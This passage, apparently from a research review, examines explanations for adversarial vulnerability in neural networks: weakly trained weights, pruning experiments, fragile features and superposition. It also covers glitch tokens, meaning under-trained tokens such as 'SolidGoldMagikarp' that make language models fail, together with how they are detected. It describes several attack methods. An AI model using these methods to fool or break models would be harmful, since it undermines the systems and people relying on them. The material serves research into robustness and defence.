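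For inputs of dimension $d$, the theorem applies to network widths between about $d^{2.4}$ and $C_4e^{d^{0.24}}$. Unless the unspecified constant $C_4$ is large, no width meets both limits until $d$ reaches about three million. The experiments therefore tell us more than the theorem does about ordinary networks. Wang and colleagues trained networks to tell zeros from ones in MNIST images of 25 to 784 pixels, and stopped training if any neuron left the lazy range. Every network had a test error below 1%, and the smallest successful perturbation shrank in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$, as predicted. When they let the weights move further, the attacker needed a larger perturbation.

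They also tried adversarial training under a limit on how far each neuron's weights could move. With 784 pixels and perturbations of length 0.2, accuracy under attack fell quickly to zero if the limit was below about $25/\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of neurons. Slightly above that threshold, the networks resisted PGD completely. For a network with 1,000 neurons, the threshold is 0.79, while each weight vector starts with a length of about 28. The network could therefore become robust with each weight vector moving less than 3% of its starting length, at least on this very easy task. This shows that a network can be robust even when its weights stay near their starting values, if they move in the right direction.

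These results also don't provide the comparison needed to test the hypothesis of Goibert and colleagues. In lazy training, all the weights stay close to their starting values, so the network has no well-trained weights to compare them with.

### Directions that train slowly

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) argue in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* that the leftover weights should matter less as training continues. With the logistic loss that Melamed and colleagues use, the trained part of the weights keeps growing while the leftover part stays the same size, so the leftover part's share of the total approaches zero. Haldar and colleagues attribute the leftover weights' effect to finite training and large starting weights. They accept that real training is always finite but doubt that leftover weights are the main cause of off-data attacks. In their theory,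 training itself produces fragile off-data weights.

Haldar, Xing and Song, with a fourth researcher, studied finite training in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (2024). The paper defines off-data directions as those in which the data vary little, rather than not at all. The directions with the most variance limit the step size of gradient descent, which slows progress in the others. If the standard deviation is $\sigma_\parallel$ in the high-variance directions and $\sigma_\perp$ in the others, the low-variance weights need a number of steps proportional to $(\sigma_\parallel/\sigma_\perp)^2$. A direction with a tenth of the standard deviation therefore takes about 100 times as many steps. The proof covers logistic regression and a two-layer linear network.

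Slow learning does harm only if the network needs the low-variance features. Haldar and colleagues give the example of telling birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot and separates most cases, but some insects have longer wings than the smallest birds, and only the beak tells those apart. The network quickly learns to use wing length and reaches a low loss long before it has learned how much weight to give the beak. Its decision boundary can then classify every training example correctly and still pass very close to some of them. This account comes closest of these to describing weak training on real data, though it too concerns directions rather than individual connections.

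To test it, Haldar and colleagues trained networks on clean images for far longer than usual. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the loss was almost zero after about 10 epochs, or passes through the training data, but accuracy under PGD kept rising for the rest of the 1,000 epochs. It rose faster with a second-order method, which adjusts the step size to each direction and brought the MNIST network to about 80% at ε = 0.3, compared with the 3.5% they quote for ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, 4,000 epochs of ordinary first-order training gave about 60% at ε = 8/255, above the 47% they quote for adversarial training.

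Results this good without adversarial training warrant caution. A network trained far beyond zero loss becomes so confident that the gradient of its loss can almost vanish. Haldar and colleagues measured robustness with PGD, an attack that follows this gradient, so some of the gain may come from flattened gradients. They could check this with the Boundary attack, which doesn't use gradients. The gain also disappeared in networks with batch normalisation, a very common type of layer that rescales activations during training. Slow convergence therefore can't fully explain why those networks are vulnerable.

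### Whether attacks leave the data

If attacks exploit leftover or slowly trained weights, their perturbations should point away from the data. Real images lie near a thin, curved region of the input space called the data manifold. Haldar, Xing and Song estimate that MNIST images vary locally in only 13 to 38 dimensions out of 784, and CIFAR-10 images in 9 to 32 out of 3,072.

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) measured how far attacks move images off the manifold. They generated images of the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating them, so they knew exactly which images were possible. They then attacked a classifier with PGD and looked for the possible image closest to each adversarial example. The closest was almost always the original image, which means the perturbation had left the manifold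 nearly at right angles. They found the same on EMNIST, where they approximated the manifold around each image from its 50 nearest neighbours.

However, random noise would give almost the same result. Fifty neighbours span at most 50 of the 784 dimensions, so about 97% of the length of a random perturbation also lies outside their subspace. The measurement shows that attacks leave the data, but not that they do so more than random noise would.

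A more direct test is to compare attacks on and off the manifold. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. They split PGD perturbations for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet into on-manifold and off-manifold parts. In their examples, the off-manifold part alone almost changed the answer, while the on-manifold part barely affected the class scores. However, the on-manifold part was much shorter, so this comparison favours the off-manifold part. They also ran attacks restricted to either on-manifold or off-manifold directions. Off-manifold attacks needed perturbations only slightly larger than unrestricted attacks did, while on-manifold attacks needed much larger ones.

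The number of directions could explain much of this difference. If a network were equally sensitive in every direction, with 50 directions on the manifold and 734 off it, the off-manifold gradient would still be $\sqrt{734/50} \approx 3.8$ times as long as the on-manifold gradient. In the setting of Melamed and colleagues, vulnerability also grows with the share of off-data directions.

Off-manifold attacks also exist for reasons other than leftover weights. Shamir and colleagues argue that training creates large gradients pointing away from the data because they make the examples easier to separate. When they trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell rapidly in the first few epochs and then fluctuated. If leftover weights were the main cause, the distance should have grown, because the network becomes more confident during training while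 the leftover gradient stays the same. The result is weak evidence against the leftover explanation because it comes from only one network.

Two further observations limit that explanation. Haldar and colleagues note that PCA removes many off-data directions but has not made networks robust in practice. Leftover weights don't explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks because, like weakly trained connections, they depend on each network's random starting weights. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) similarly attributes failed transfer to off-manifold perturbations that suit only the network used to create them.

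### Tokens that a language model has hardly seen

Language models contain a clearer case of barely trained parameters. A tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model stores a list of trained numbers, called an embedding, for each one. Developers usually build the tokenizer from a different, smaller collection of text than they use to train the model, so some tokens hardly ever occur in training. These are often called glitch tokens, and the best known is "SolidGoldMagikarp". They can make a model produce garbled or invented text.

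The cause is the same as for a pixel that is always black. The model looks up an embedding only when its token occurs, so the embedding of a missing token receives no gradient from the data. Land and Bartolo (2024) explain in *Fishing for Magikarp* that such an embedding either stays at its starting value, which is usually small, or shrinks towards zero under weight decay. An embedding's length is therefore a simple indicator of how much training it received. Here the untrained direction corresponds to a particular set of weights, so the weak training is easy to find.

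Some models use the same embeddings to read tokens and to predict them. In those models, every training step changes the embeddings of unused tokens too, pushing them in a common direction that makes the model unlikely to predict them. Land and Bartolo average the embeddings of tokens known to be unused, call the result $u$, and measure how far each embedding $E_i$ points away from it:

$$C_i=1-\frac{E_i\cdot u}{\|E_i\|\,\|u\|}.$$

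A small distance suggests an under-trained token. The researchers then ask the model to repeat each of the most suspicious 2% of tokens. A token counts as confirmed if the model gives it a probability below 1% on every prompt.

They validated the indicators on OLMo, an open model whose training data they could inspect. The indicators correlated strongly with how often each token occurred in that data, from the rarest tokens to the most common. The repetition test confirmed 191 of the 49,575 tokens they checked. When they tested only the most suspicious 2%, they still found 175 of those 191. The table shows how the number of confirmed tokens varied between models.

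| Model | Tokenizer | Candidates tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | 999 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | GPT-NeoX | 993 | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | 993 | 178 |

GPT-NeoX has the fewest because its developers used the same data for the tokenizer and the model. OLMo reuses that tokenizer with different training data and has almost 18 times as many. The models differ in other ways, but the comparison supports the view that a lack of training causes the failures.

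Later work has looked for faster ways to find these tokens and ways to repair them. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) finds them using the tendency of their embeddings to cluster together. Across eight models, its method reached an average precision of up to 99.4% but a recall of 63.2%, so it missed more than a third of them. *GlitchProber* (2024) criticises the reliance on word frequency and embeddings and proposes a new detector and a repair. *GlitchPatch* (2026) repairs the problem without changing the model's weights, by splitting the affected text into different tokens.

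Glitch tokens show that an input can make a model fail by reaching parameters that training neglected. As with an adversarial image, a person may notice nothing especially difficult about the input. But replacing one token with another swaps a whole embedding, so it is not a small perturbation of the kind a limit ε allows. The failures also differ because a glitch token gives the model little or no learned information, while an adversarial image still contains most of the evidence for its correct class, which the attack has to outweigh.

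## What happens when weak connections are removed

If weakly trained connections make a network vulnerable, removing them should make it harder to fool. Pruning is the most direct test of this claim so far. The results are mixed, and in nearly all the experiments researchers retrained the network after pruning, which makes it hard to tell what the removed connections were doing.

### Fewer paths from pixel to score

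Goibert and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect pruning to help. In a ReLU network, a path runs from an input pixel to a class score through one neuron in each layer. It is active for an image if every edge along it carries some signal in the induced graph. They prove that the derivative of the score for class $k$ with respect to pixel $j$ is a sum over the active paths that connect the two:

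$$\frac{\partial g(x)_k}{\partial x_j}=\sum_{\alpha}W(\alpha),\qquad W(\alpha)=\prod_{l=1}^{L}w_l(\alpha).$$

Here $w_l(\alpha)$ is the network weight that path $\alpha$ uses in layer $l$. The derivatives for all pixels and classes form the Jacobian matrix, and Goibert and colleagues use its overall size as a proxy for vulnerability. Removing the paths with the largest products would shrink the Jacobian but would probably reduce accuracy on clean inputs. They instead suggest pruning under-optimised edges to reduce the number of active paths.

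However, the products can be positive or negative, so they can cancel. Suppose two active paths connect a pixel to a score, with products of 3.0 and −2.9. The derivative is their sum, 0.1. Removing the weaker path raises it to 3.0, which makes the score thirty times as sensitive to that pixel.

Whether pruning helps therefore depends on how the weak paths relate to the others. If 900 paths each contribute 0.1 with a random sign, their sum is typically about 0.1 × √900 = 3 in size. Removing 600 of them lowers this to about 1.7. But if training has arranged the weak paths to offset stronger ones, pruning removes that offset and can make the total larger. The formula applies in both cases, so it doesn't show which is typical.

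A smaller Jacobian is also no guarantee of robustness. Halving all the weights in a final linear layer without bias terms halves the Jacobian, but it halves the class scores too, so exactly the same perturbations fool the network. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, use a measure that avoids this problem. Within a chosen distance of $x$, no perturbation smaller than

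$$\min_{k\neq h(x)}\frac{g(x)_{h(x)}-g(x)_k}{L_k}$$

can change the answer. The numerator is the winning class's lead over class $k$, and $L_k$ is the fastest rate at which that lead can change near $x$. Pruning can shrink both.

Guo and colleagues prove that an upper bound on $L_k$ falls, on average, as more weights are removed at random. But the guaranteed part of the decrease comes from the chance that every neuron in the last hidden layer switches off, which leaves the network unresponsive to its input. After 90% of the weights are removed at random, a neuron with 300 inputs has about a 2 in 100 trillion chance of losing all of them, so the theorem guarantees almost no decrease for a network of ordinary size. It also gives no reason to single out weakly trained connections, because it concerns random removal.

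*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) proves a stronger result for reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to choose actions. Pruning alone never lowers certified robustness, the robustness that a mathematical bound guarantees. This is compatible with the two-path example because the bound depends on the size of the weights. A bound that adds up absolute values would fall from 5.9 to 3.0 when the weaker path is removed, even though the true derivative rises.

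The paper also warns that further training can enlarge the remaining weights and undo the gain. In its experiments with a simulated hopping robot, robustness rose until about 40% of the weights had been removed, after which the robot's ordinary performance got worse.

### One small experiment on MNIST

Goibert and colleagues pruned a LeNet trained on MNIST, following Frankle and Carbin's procedure but choosing which weights to remove using their own definition of under-optimised edges. They then attacked the pruned networks with PGD. They conclude that some pruning might improve robustness and that removing about 67% of the weights looks favourable. In their poster, they make the stronger claim that under-optimised edges are "a major flaw for Neural Nets' robustness".

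Goibert and colleagues tested one small network, one dataset and one attack, and they report no comparison with removing random or well-trained connections. They also appear to have singled out 67% removal after seeing the results. Frankle and Carbin's procedure resets and retrains the surviving weights after every round of removal, and at their usual rate it takes five rounds to remove 67%. The attacked network was therefore newly trained, and its robustness could come from that training.

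The removed connections also include many that the detector never examined. On MNIST, it used only the lowest-ranked 2.5% of connections to detect attacks, while removing 67% takes away about 27 times as many.

### Pruning networks trained on clean images

Guo and colleagues ran a larger set of experiments on four normally trained networks, two for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10. They repeatedly removed the smallest weights and retrained the rest. Accuracy under attack rose with moderate pruning but fell once they removed too many weights. In some cases it dropped sharply before accuracy on clean inputs did.

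They also tested two very sparse MNIST networks from earlier work. The first, with 98.2% of its weights removed, classified 38.2% of FGSM examples correctly, compared with 26.6% for the unpruned version. But the average $L_2$ perturbation needed to fool it fell from 1.39 to 1.11, so by that measure it was easier to attack. The second, with 99.1% removed, was worse on both measures.

A network can also gain robustness without losing any connections. When Guo and colleagues penalised large activations during training, the share of inactive neurons feeding the last layer of one MNIST network rose from 45% to 76%. Its accuracy on FGSM examples rose from 28.6% to 39.9%, and clean accuracy stayed about the same. With 95% of those neurons inactive, accuracy under attack fell to 21.0%. The 11.3-point gain at 76% is about as large as the gain in the first sparse network, so an improvement after pruning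 does not necessarily mean that the removed connections were harmful.

The effect of removing weak connections also depends on the norm used to limit the attack. The neuron described earlier has 700 weights of size 0.02 and 84 of size 0.3. Under an $L_\infty$ limit, an attacker can change every pixel by up to $\varepsilon$, which changes the neuron's total by up to $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. Removing the small weights lowers that sum from 39.2 to 25.2, a drop of 36%. Under an $L_2$ limit, the largest possible change is proportional to the Euclidean length of the weight vector, which falls only from 2.80 to 2.75. Many small weights can therefore add substantial vulnerability to $L_\infty$ attacks but almost none to $L_2$ attacks. Guo and colleagues found this pattern in linear classifiers, but in deep networks moderate pruning helped against both kinds of attack.

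In *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries*, Merkle, Samsinger and Schöttle (2021) compared nine pruning methods, three of them random, on four ordinarily trained networks. They halved the number of weights at each step and retrained. The table shows accuracies for a ResNet18 trained on ten ImageNet classes, after they removed the smallest weights across the whole network.

| Weights removed | Clean images | PGD, ε = 1/255 | Carlini-Wagner, $L_2$ size 20 |
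|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 34.8% | 34.5% |
| 50% | 86.2% | 37.7% | 34.3% |
| 75% | 86.6% | 34.7% | 32.7% |
| 87.5% | 86.8% | 25.8% | 30.9% |
| 93.75% | 86.0% | 15.8% | 23.6% |

Removing half the weights raised accuracy under PGD by 3 percentage points, or about eight of the 256 test images. Merkle and colleagues averaged five runs, but a gain this small could depend on the choice of images. The losses at high pruning rates are much larger. With nearly 94% of the weights removed, the network classified clean images as well as before, but its accuracy under PGD was less than half the original. If the connections that clean inputs don't need were the main source of vulnerability, removing them should have raised accuracy under attack.

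As a control, Merkle and colleagues removed 93.75% of the weights at random and retrained the network. Clean accuracy was 86.2%, about the same as when they removed the smallest weights. Retraining evidently made up for the loss in both cases, so the result is weak evidence of what the removed connections had been doing.

Merkle and colleagues saw clearer gains against Carlini and Wagner's attack when they removed whole filters. Even at high pruning rates, some of these networks were more robust than the unpruned one. But when they removed a large share of the filters, choosing them at random left the network more robust than choosing those with the smallest weights. This suggests that the gain did not come specifically from removing weak filters.

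Other studies of ordinary networks disagree. Guo and colleagues note that two papers from 2018 reached opposite conclusions. Ye, Wang and colleagues presented pruning as part of a defence, while Wang, Ding and colleagues found pruned networks more vulnerable. Jordao and Pedrini (2021), in *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*, report that removing filters or whole layers improves robustness without adversarial training. They attribute this to regularisation, meaning that a smaller network overfits less. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, object that this study relied on FGSM, which is a weak test because it takes only one step.

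### Pruning networks trained on attacks

In adversarially trained networks, a connection that contributes little to clean accuracy may still be important, because training has already used the available weights to resist attacks. Early results suggested this. *Adversarial Robustness vs Model Compression, or Both?* (2019) found that pruning during adversarial training could preserve robustness, but that a small network trained from scratch could not reach both high robustness and high clean accuracy, even when it inherited its starting weights from the large one. *HYDRA* (2020) trained separate networks at different levels of sparsity and found that sparsity reduced the robustness of adversarially trained networks by a larger proportion than it reduced the accuracy of ordinary networks.

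Later methods choose which weights or features to remove with the aim of improving robustness. *Adversarial Neural Pruning with Latent Vulnerability Suppression* (Madaan, Shin and Hwang, 2020) describes a method that learns to remove the internal features that attacks distort most. If removing them improves robustness, that shows some features are harmful. It doesn't show that weakly trained connections are responsible, because distorted features can have well-trained connections.

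Piras and colleagues surveyed 26 methods for producing pruned networks that resist attacks and retested the ones that had working code. They used AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no manual tuning, with ε = 8/255. For five methods that prune an already trained network, they also tested the unpruned version. The table shows accuracy under attack for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Unpruned | 90% removed | 99% removed |
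|---|---|---|---|
| RADMM | 44.4% | 43.7% | 37.2% |
| HYDRA | 46.9% | 43.3% | 38.8% |
| HARP | 49.5% | 45.4% | 45.5% |
| MAD | 43.5% | 41.1% | 29.3% |
| PwoA | 49.5% | 45.4% | 29.0% |

All five pruning methods lost robustness when they removed 90% of the weights, although they are designed to keep the weights that matter most for robustness. Lower clean accuracy does not explain this, because clean accuracy rose for RADMM, HARP and PwoA at the same pruning rate. But HYDRA gained 1 percentage point of robustness on a VGG16 for CIFAR-10, and HARP gained 3.3 on a ResNet18 for the house-number dataset. Piras and colleagues relied less on the house-number results because they had to adapt several methods to that dataset and some failed to train properly.

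The benchmark removes at least 90% of individual weights, so it could miss the effect of removing only a small group of harmful connections. Removing those might help at first, but losing useful connections might then outweigh the benefit.

Confirming even small gains requires strong attacks. When Piras and colleagues used AutoAttack on networks that the original papers had tested only with PGD, they measured robustness 1.7 to 6.4 percentage points below the published figures. Goibert and colleagues' LeNet result also relies on PGD alone. The ranking of pruning methods can also change with perturbation size. In one comparison of three methods, HARP was best against small perturbations, FlyingBird was usually best around 8/255, and HYDRA was best against larger ones.

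*Sparsity Winning Twice* (2022), which introduced FlyingBird, offers another reason pruning might help. Adversarially trained networks often resist attacks on their training images much better than attacks on new ones, and sparsity reduces this gap. Pruning may therefore help by limiting overfitting, regardless of which connections it removes.

What a network learns after pruning can affect its robustness more than the loss of connections does. *Pruning Adversarially Robust Neural Networks without Adversarial Examples* (2022) pruned a robust MNIST network to a quarter of its size while training it with the ordinary classification loss. The pruned network had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding a second term to the loss raised this to 47.5% at the same pruning rate. Neither version generated new adversarial examples during pruning.

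Untrained connections can also contribute to robustness. *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2021) searched randomly initialised networks for subnetworks that resist attacks without training the weights. When Piras and colleagues retested the method with 90% of the weights removed, a VGG16 on CIFAR-10 correctly classified 75.8% of clean images and 27.0% of attacked ones. A ResNet18 reached only 14.3% under attack, but Piras and colleagues had trouble reproducing the original results and fell short by about 15 percentage points. Both figures under attack are well above zero, so choosing which untrained weights to keep can make a network partly robust.

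### Whether robustness requires surplus weights

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a result that seems to contradict the case for pruning. A model can usually fit $n$ training examples with about $n$ parameters. But if the labels contain some noise and the model fits them more closely than the noise should allow, its output must change quickly somewhere. For a model with $p$ parameters and inputs of dimension $d$, the Lipschitz constant, which is the fastest rate of change anywhere, must be at least about

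$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

A smooth fit therefore needs about $nd$ parameters, $d$ times as many as fitting the data without requiring smoothness. For MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, $nd$ is about 47 million, although the effective dimension of the images is much lower than 784. The theorem assumes that the inputs are spread out in a particular way across many dimensions and that the parameters are not extremely large.

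This explains why surplus weights may be useful, but it doesn't show that the weakly trained ones are. The formula gives only a minimum sensitivity. Removing two-thirds of the weights raises that minimum by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, but an ordinary network may be far more sensitive than the minimum, so pruning could still make it less sensitive. A pruned network may also stop fitting the noisy labels, in which case the minimum no longer applies.

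The theorem also doesn't support the opposite claim, that surplus weights cause the vulnerability. Having enough parameters makes a smooth fit possible, but ordinary training may not find one. The theorem also covers only the number of parameters, not how training changed them. A network might need 10 million well-trained weights and still have a million leftover ones that make it easier to fool.

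Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, identify a different risk in networks where a few neurons or directions carry most of the total weight, which makes the rest easy to remove. Suppose a layer's total squared weight is spread evenly over 100 directions. If training concentrates the same total evenly in four directions, the layer can amplify a perturbation along one of them five times as much. They report that attacks exploit such directions and that the weakness persists under adversarial training.

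Barsbey and colleagues' result is about how strength is distributed across a network's directions, not about deletion. Removing the weakest directions leaves the strongest ones just as strong. Still, the result gives a reason to doubt that a network that relies on a few strong directions would be safer, since an attacker could use those directions. It covers only this structured kind of concentration, while Goibert and colleagues select individual connections. For individual weights, Barsbey and colleagues cite recent work in which moderate sparsity improved robustness and excessive sparsity harmed it.

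### A test without retraining

Most of the experiments above remove connections because they are small or unimportant for robustness. None compares removing weakly trained connections with removing an equal number of others while keeping the remaining weights unchanged. *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023), a review, describes methods that prune before, after or alternately with adversarial training, so their results also mix the effects of pruning and training.

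A causal test would start with several trained networks and their saved starting weights. Researchers would rank the connections in each layer by how far their weights moved during training, then make three pruned copies of each network. One copy would lose the 10% of connections that moved least, another the 10% that moved most, and the third a random 10%. All three copies must lose the same number of connections from any given layer, because how pruning is spread across layers can greatly affect accuracy under attack. When Piras and colleagues removed the smallest 99% of weights from a ResNet18, accuracy under attack was 30.0% with the same pruning rate in every layer and 37.0% with rates adapted to each layer.

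As in the route measurement, the researchers would also need a control for small weights. From a fourth copy, they would remove a matched group of connections whose weights ended up similar to those of the weak group but changed more during training. They would report clean accuracy for every copy and compare robustness only on images that all the copies classify correctly.

Setting a weight to zero also removes its average contribution to the next neuron, which can affect how the network processes every image. To limit this, the researchers could replace each removed connection's signal with its average over clean images. They would not retrain any of the copies of the network.

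A first test would use adversarial examples made against the intact network. If those examples work through weakly trained connections, removing these connections should restore the correct answer more often than removing a matched group of other connections. The comparison is essential because many adversarial images lie just beyond the class boundary, where almost any change to the network might restore the correct answer. If removing the weakly trained connections corrected 40% of the images and removing the matched group corrected 38%, weak training would explain very little of the effect.

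The second test would run new AutoAttack and Boundary attacks on each copy and record the smallest perturbation that succeeds. If the old adversarial examples fail on the copy without weak connections but new ones of the same size succeed, the original attacks depended on the weak connections, but removing those connections did not make the network more robust. If new attacks need larger perturbations on that copy than on the others, the weak connections are a cause of the vulnerability.

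In a further test, the researchers would leave the network intact and run an adversarial image through it, but give the weakly trained connections the signals they carried for the clean original. If this restored the correct answer, and doing the same with the matched connections did not, they could conclude that the attack depends on the weakly trained ones. The test cannot change clean accuracy, because a clean image's signals would be replaced with identical ones. The researchers should repeat all three tests with connections ranked by magnitude increase and by final magnitude instead of movement, since each ranking selects different connections.

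## Explanations that blame well-trained parts of the network

The pruning experiments do not rule out that attacks mainly use well-trained connections, as several explanations of adversarial examples imply. These explanations attribute adversarial examples to the features a network learns, the way it stores them, or the kind of solution that training reaches. Most also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, which the weak-connection hypothesis does not.

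### Features that are useful but fragile

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks are vulnerable because they learn patterns that really do predict the class but that a small perturbation can reverse. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled $y=\pm1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robust if it still does so after an attacker has done their worst:

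$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0 .$$

A non-robust feature helps predict the correct label, but a small adversarial change to the input can make it misleading. The shape of an ear is probably robust, while a faint texture that is more common in cat photographs may not be. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so the network uses both kinds of feature.

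To test this, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image until a normally trained network assigned it to a chosen target class, then labelled the image as that class. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled, with pictures of dogs marked "cat". They trained a new network on this set and tested it on clean images with correct labels. With randomly chosen targets, the new network reached 63.3% accuracy, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original images. On a reduced version of ImageNet, it reached 87.9%, compared with 96.6%.

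In a harder version, the target class depended on the original class, so every dog might be labeled "cat". A network that relied on visible shapes would then classify clean images of dogs as cats and score close to zero. The new network scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the reduced ImageNet, so it must have learned much from the perturbations.

This result is hard to explain if attacks work only through weakly trained connections. Those connections partly differ between networks, so a perturbation tailored to one network's connections should be an arbitrary pattern for another network, and learning that pattern would not help the second network recognise clean images. The perturbations evidently contained patterns that occur in real photographs of the target class.

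A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Ilyas and colleagues built training images that kept only the features an adversarially trained network used. A network trained on these images in the ordinary way had good accuracy under attack. Ordinary training presumably leaves many connections weakly trained whatever the images are, yet this network was much more robust than one trained on the original images. However, the experiment did not measure the weights, so the new images could also have changed how many connections stayed weak.

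Goh (2019) objects in *Robust Feature Leakage* that attacks may also add faint traces of robust features. He found that such traces could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the random-target version. The objection is weaker against the fixed-target version, where the obvious robust features point to the wrong class.

### Adversarial examples without useful features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that fragile features cannot be the whole explanation. He constructed adversarial examples that fool one network $f$ but not ten others, $f_i$, trained from different starting weights. His attack minimises

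$$L(f,x,y_{target})+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x,y).$$

The first term pushes $f$ towards the target class, and the second keeps the other networks predicting the correct class. All the networks were ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-10. Nakkiran then tested the examples on a newly trained ResNet18 and repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets.

| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | Clean accuracy after training on the relabelled examples |
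|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $L_\infty$ size 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's attack, same size | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| PGD, $L_2$ size 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| Nakkiran's attack, same size | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

Nakkiran's adversarial examples almost never transferred to other networks. A network trained on them learned almost nothing useful about clean images and instead learned to match the visible shapes to their wrong labels. These perturbations exploit peculiarities of one trained network, as an attack through weakly trained connections should. But Nakkiran did not trace the connections involved, and networks can also differ in how they use well-trained ones.

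He also built a task without fragile features. The images are all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. He trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to change its answer on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

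The network became fragile because it kept training to fit the wrong labels. This result comes from an artificial task, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that too little training causes fragility.

In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues say they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They add that Nakkiran's results strengthen the link between useful features and transfer, since the examples without useful features are the ones that fail to transfer. In their original paper, they had trained five architectures on relabelled examples made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these examples were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

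*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the fragile features are. It compares four ways of training networks, including self-supervised methods, which learn from images without class labels. Robust features remained useful in all four, but fragile features taken from attacks on ordinary classifiers became largely useless in self-supervised training. The paper therefore describes the fragile features as shortcuts specific to one way of training. It also found that training on robust features alone did not make networks robust in general.

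These results weaken the claim that fragile features are a basic property of the data, but they give little support to the weak-connection hypothesis, because a shortcut that many classifiers learn independently is still a product of training. Goibert and colleagues themselves accept that fragile features explain some attacks.

### Features that share dimensions

A layer can store more features than it has dimensions, a condition known as superposition. For example, ResNet-18 computes scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes from a layer with 512 dimensions. If feature $i$ has the direction $v_i$ and the strength $a_i$, the layer's activations are $h=\sum_i a_iv_i$. Reading feature $j$ back, with every direction scaled to length 1, gives

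$$v_j^\top h=a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i).$$

The sum is interference from the other features. It would be zero if all the directions were at right angles to each other, but a layer can have only as many perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. On clean images, most features are inactive, so the interference stays small.

An attacker can activate many overlapping features at once. Suppose 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.05. Raising each by 0.1 raises the reading of the target by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5, while raising the target itself by 0.1 adds only 0.1. The perturbation looks like noise because the 100 features need not share anything except their overlap with the target.

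*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested this in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. The rarer each feature is in the training data, the more features the network stores. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks, varying how rare the features were, and attacked each with perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack.

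The one exception was that vulnerability dropped when the networks stored features in pairs that point in opposite directions. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) treats positive overlaps as the harmful kind, and this distinction may explain the drop. In an opposite pair, activating one feature pushes the reading of the other below zero, and ReLU sets it to zero.

Adversarial training reduced the number of features these small networks stored. Average interference was about twice as high in a normally trained network as in a robust one.

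The evidence from real networks is less direct because Gorton and Lewis could not change the amount of superposition in them. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained ResNet18s more accurately than those of an ordinary one, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. However, *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition. On simple tasks, networks with spare capacity stored more features after adversarial training.

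Gorton and Lewis also counted the autoencoder features that each image activated in the ordinary ResNet18. In the last group of layers, clean images activated 126 features on average and PGD examples activated 351. Goibert and colleagues attribute this kind of diffuse signal to weakly trained connections, but here it consists of features the network uses, so a diffuse signal alone does not show that an attack uses weak connections. FGSM examples activated only 128 features in the same layers, so part of the increase under PGD may occur because PGD tends to keep raising the loss after the network's answer has changed.

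Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a task in which they could always calculate the true class. The input contains separate pieces of evidence for each of $k$ classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. A network without ReLU compresses the input to $m$ dimensions with a matrix $W_e$ and then scores each class with a vector $w_c$. The perturbation that best raises class $t$ over class $s$ is

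$$\delta\propto W_e^\top(w_t-w_s).$$

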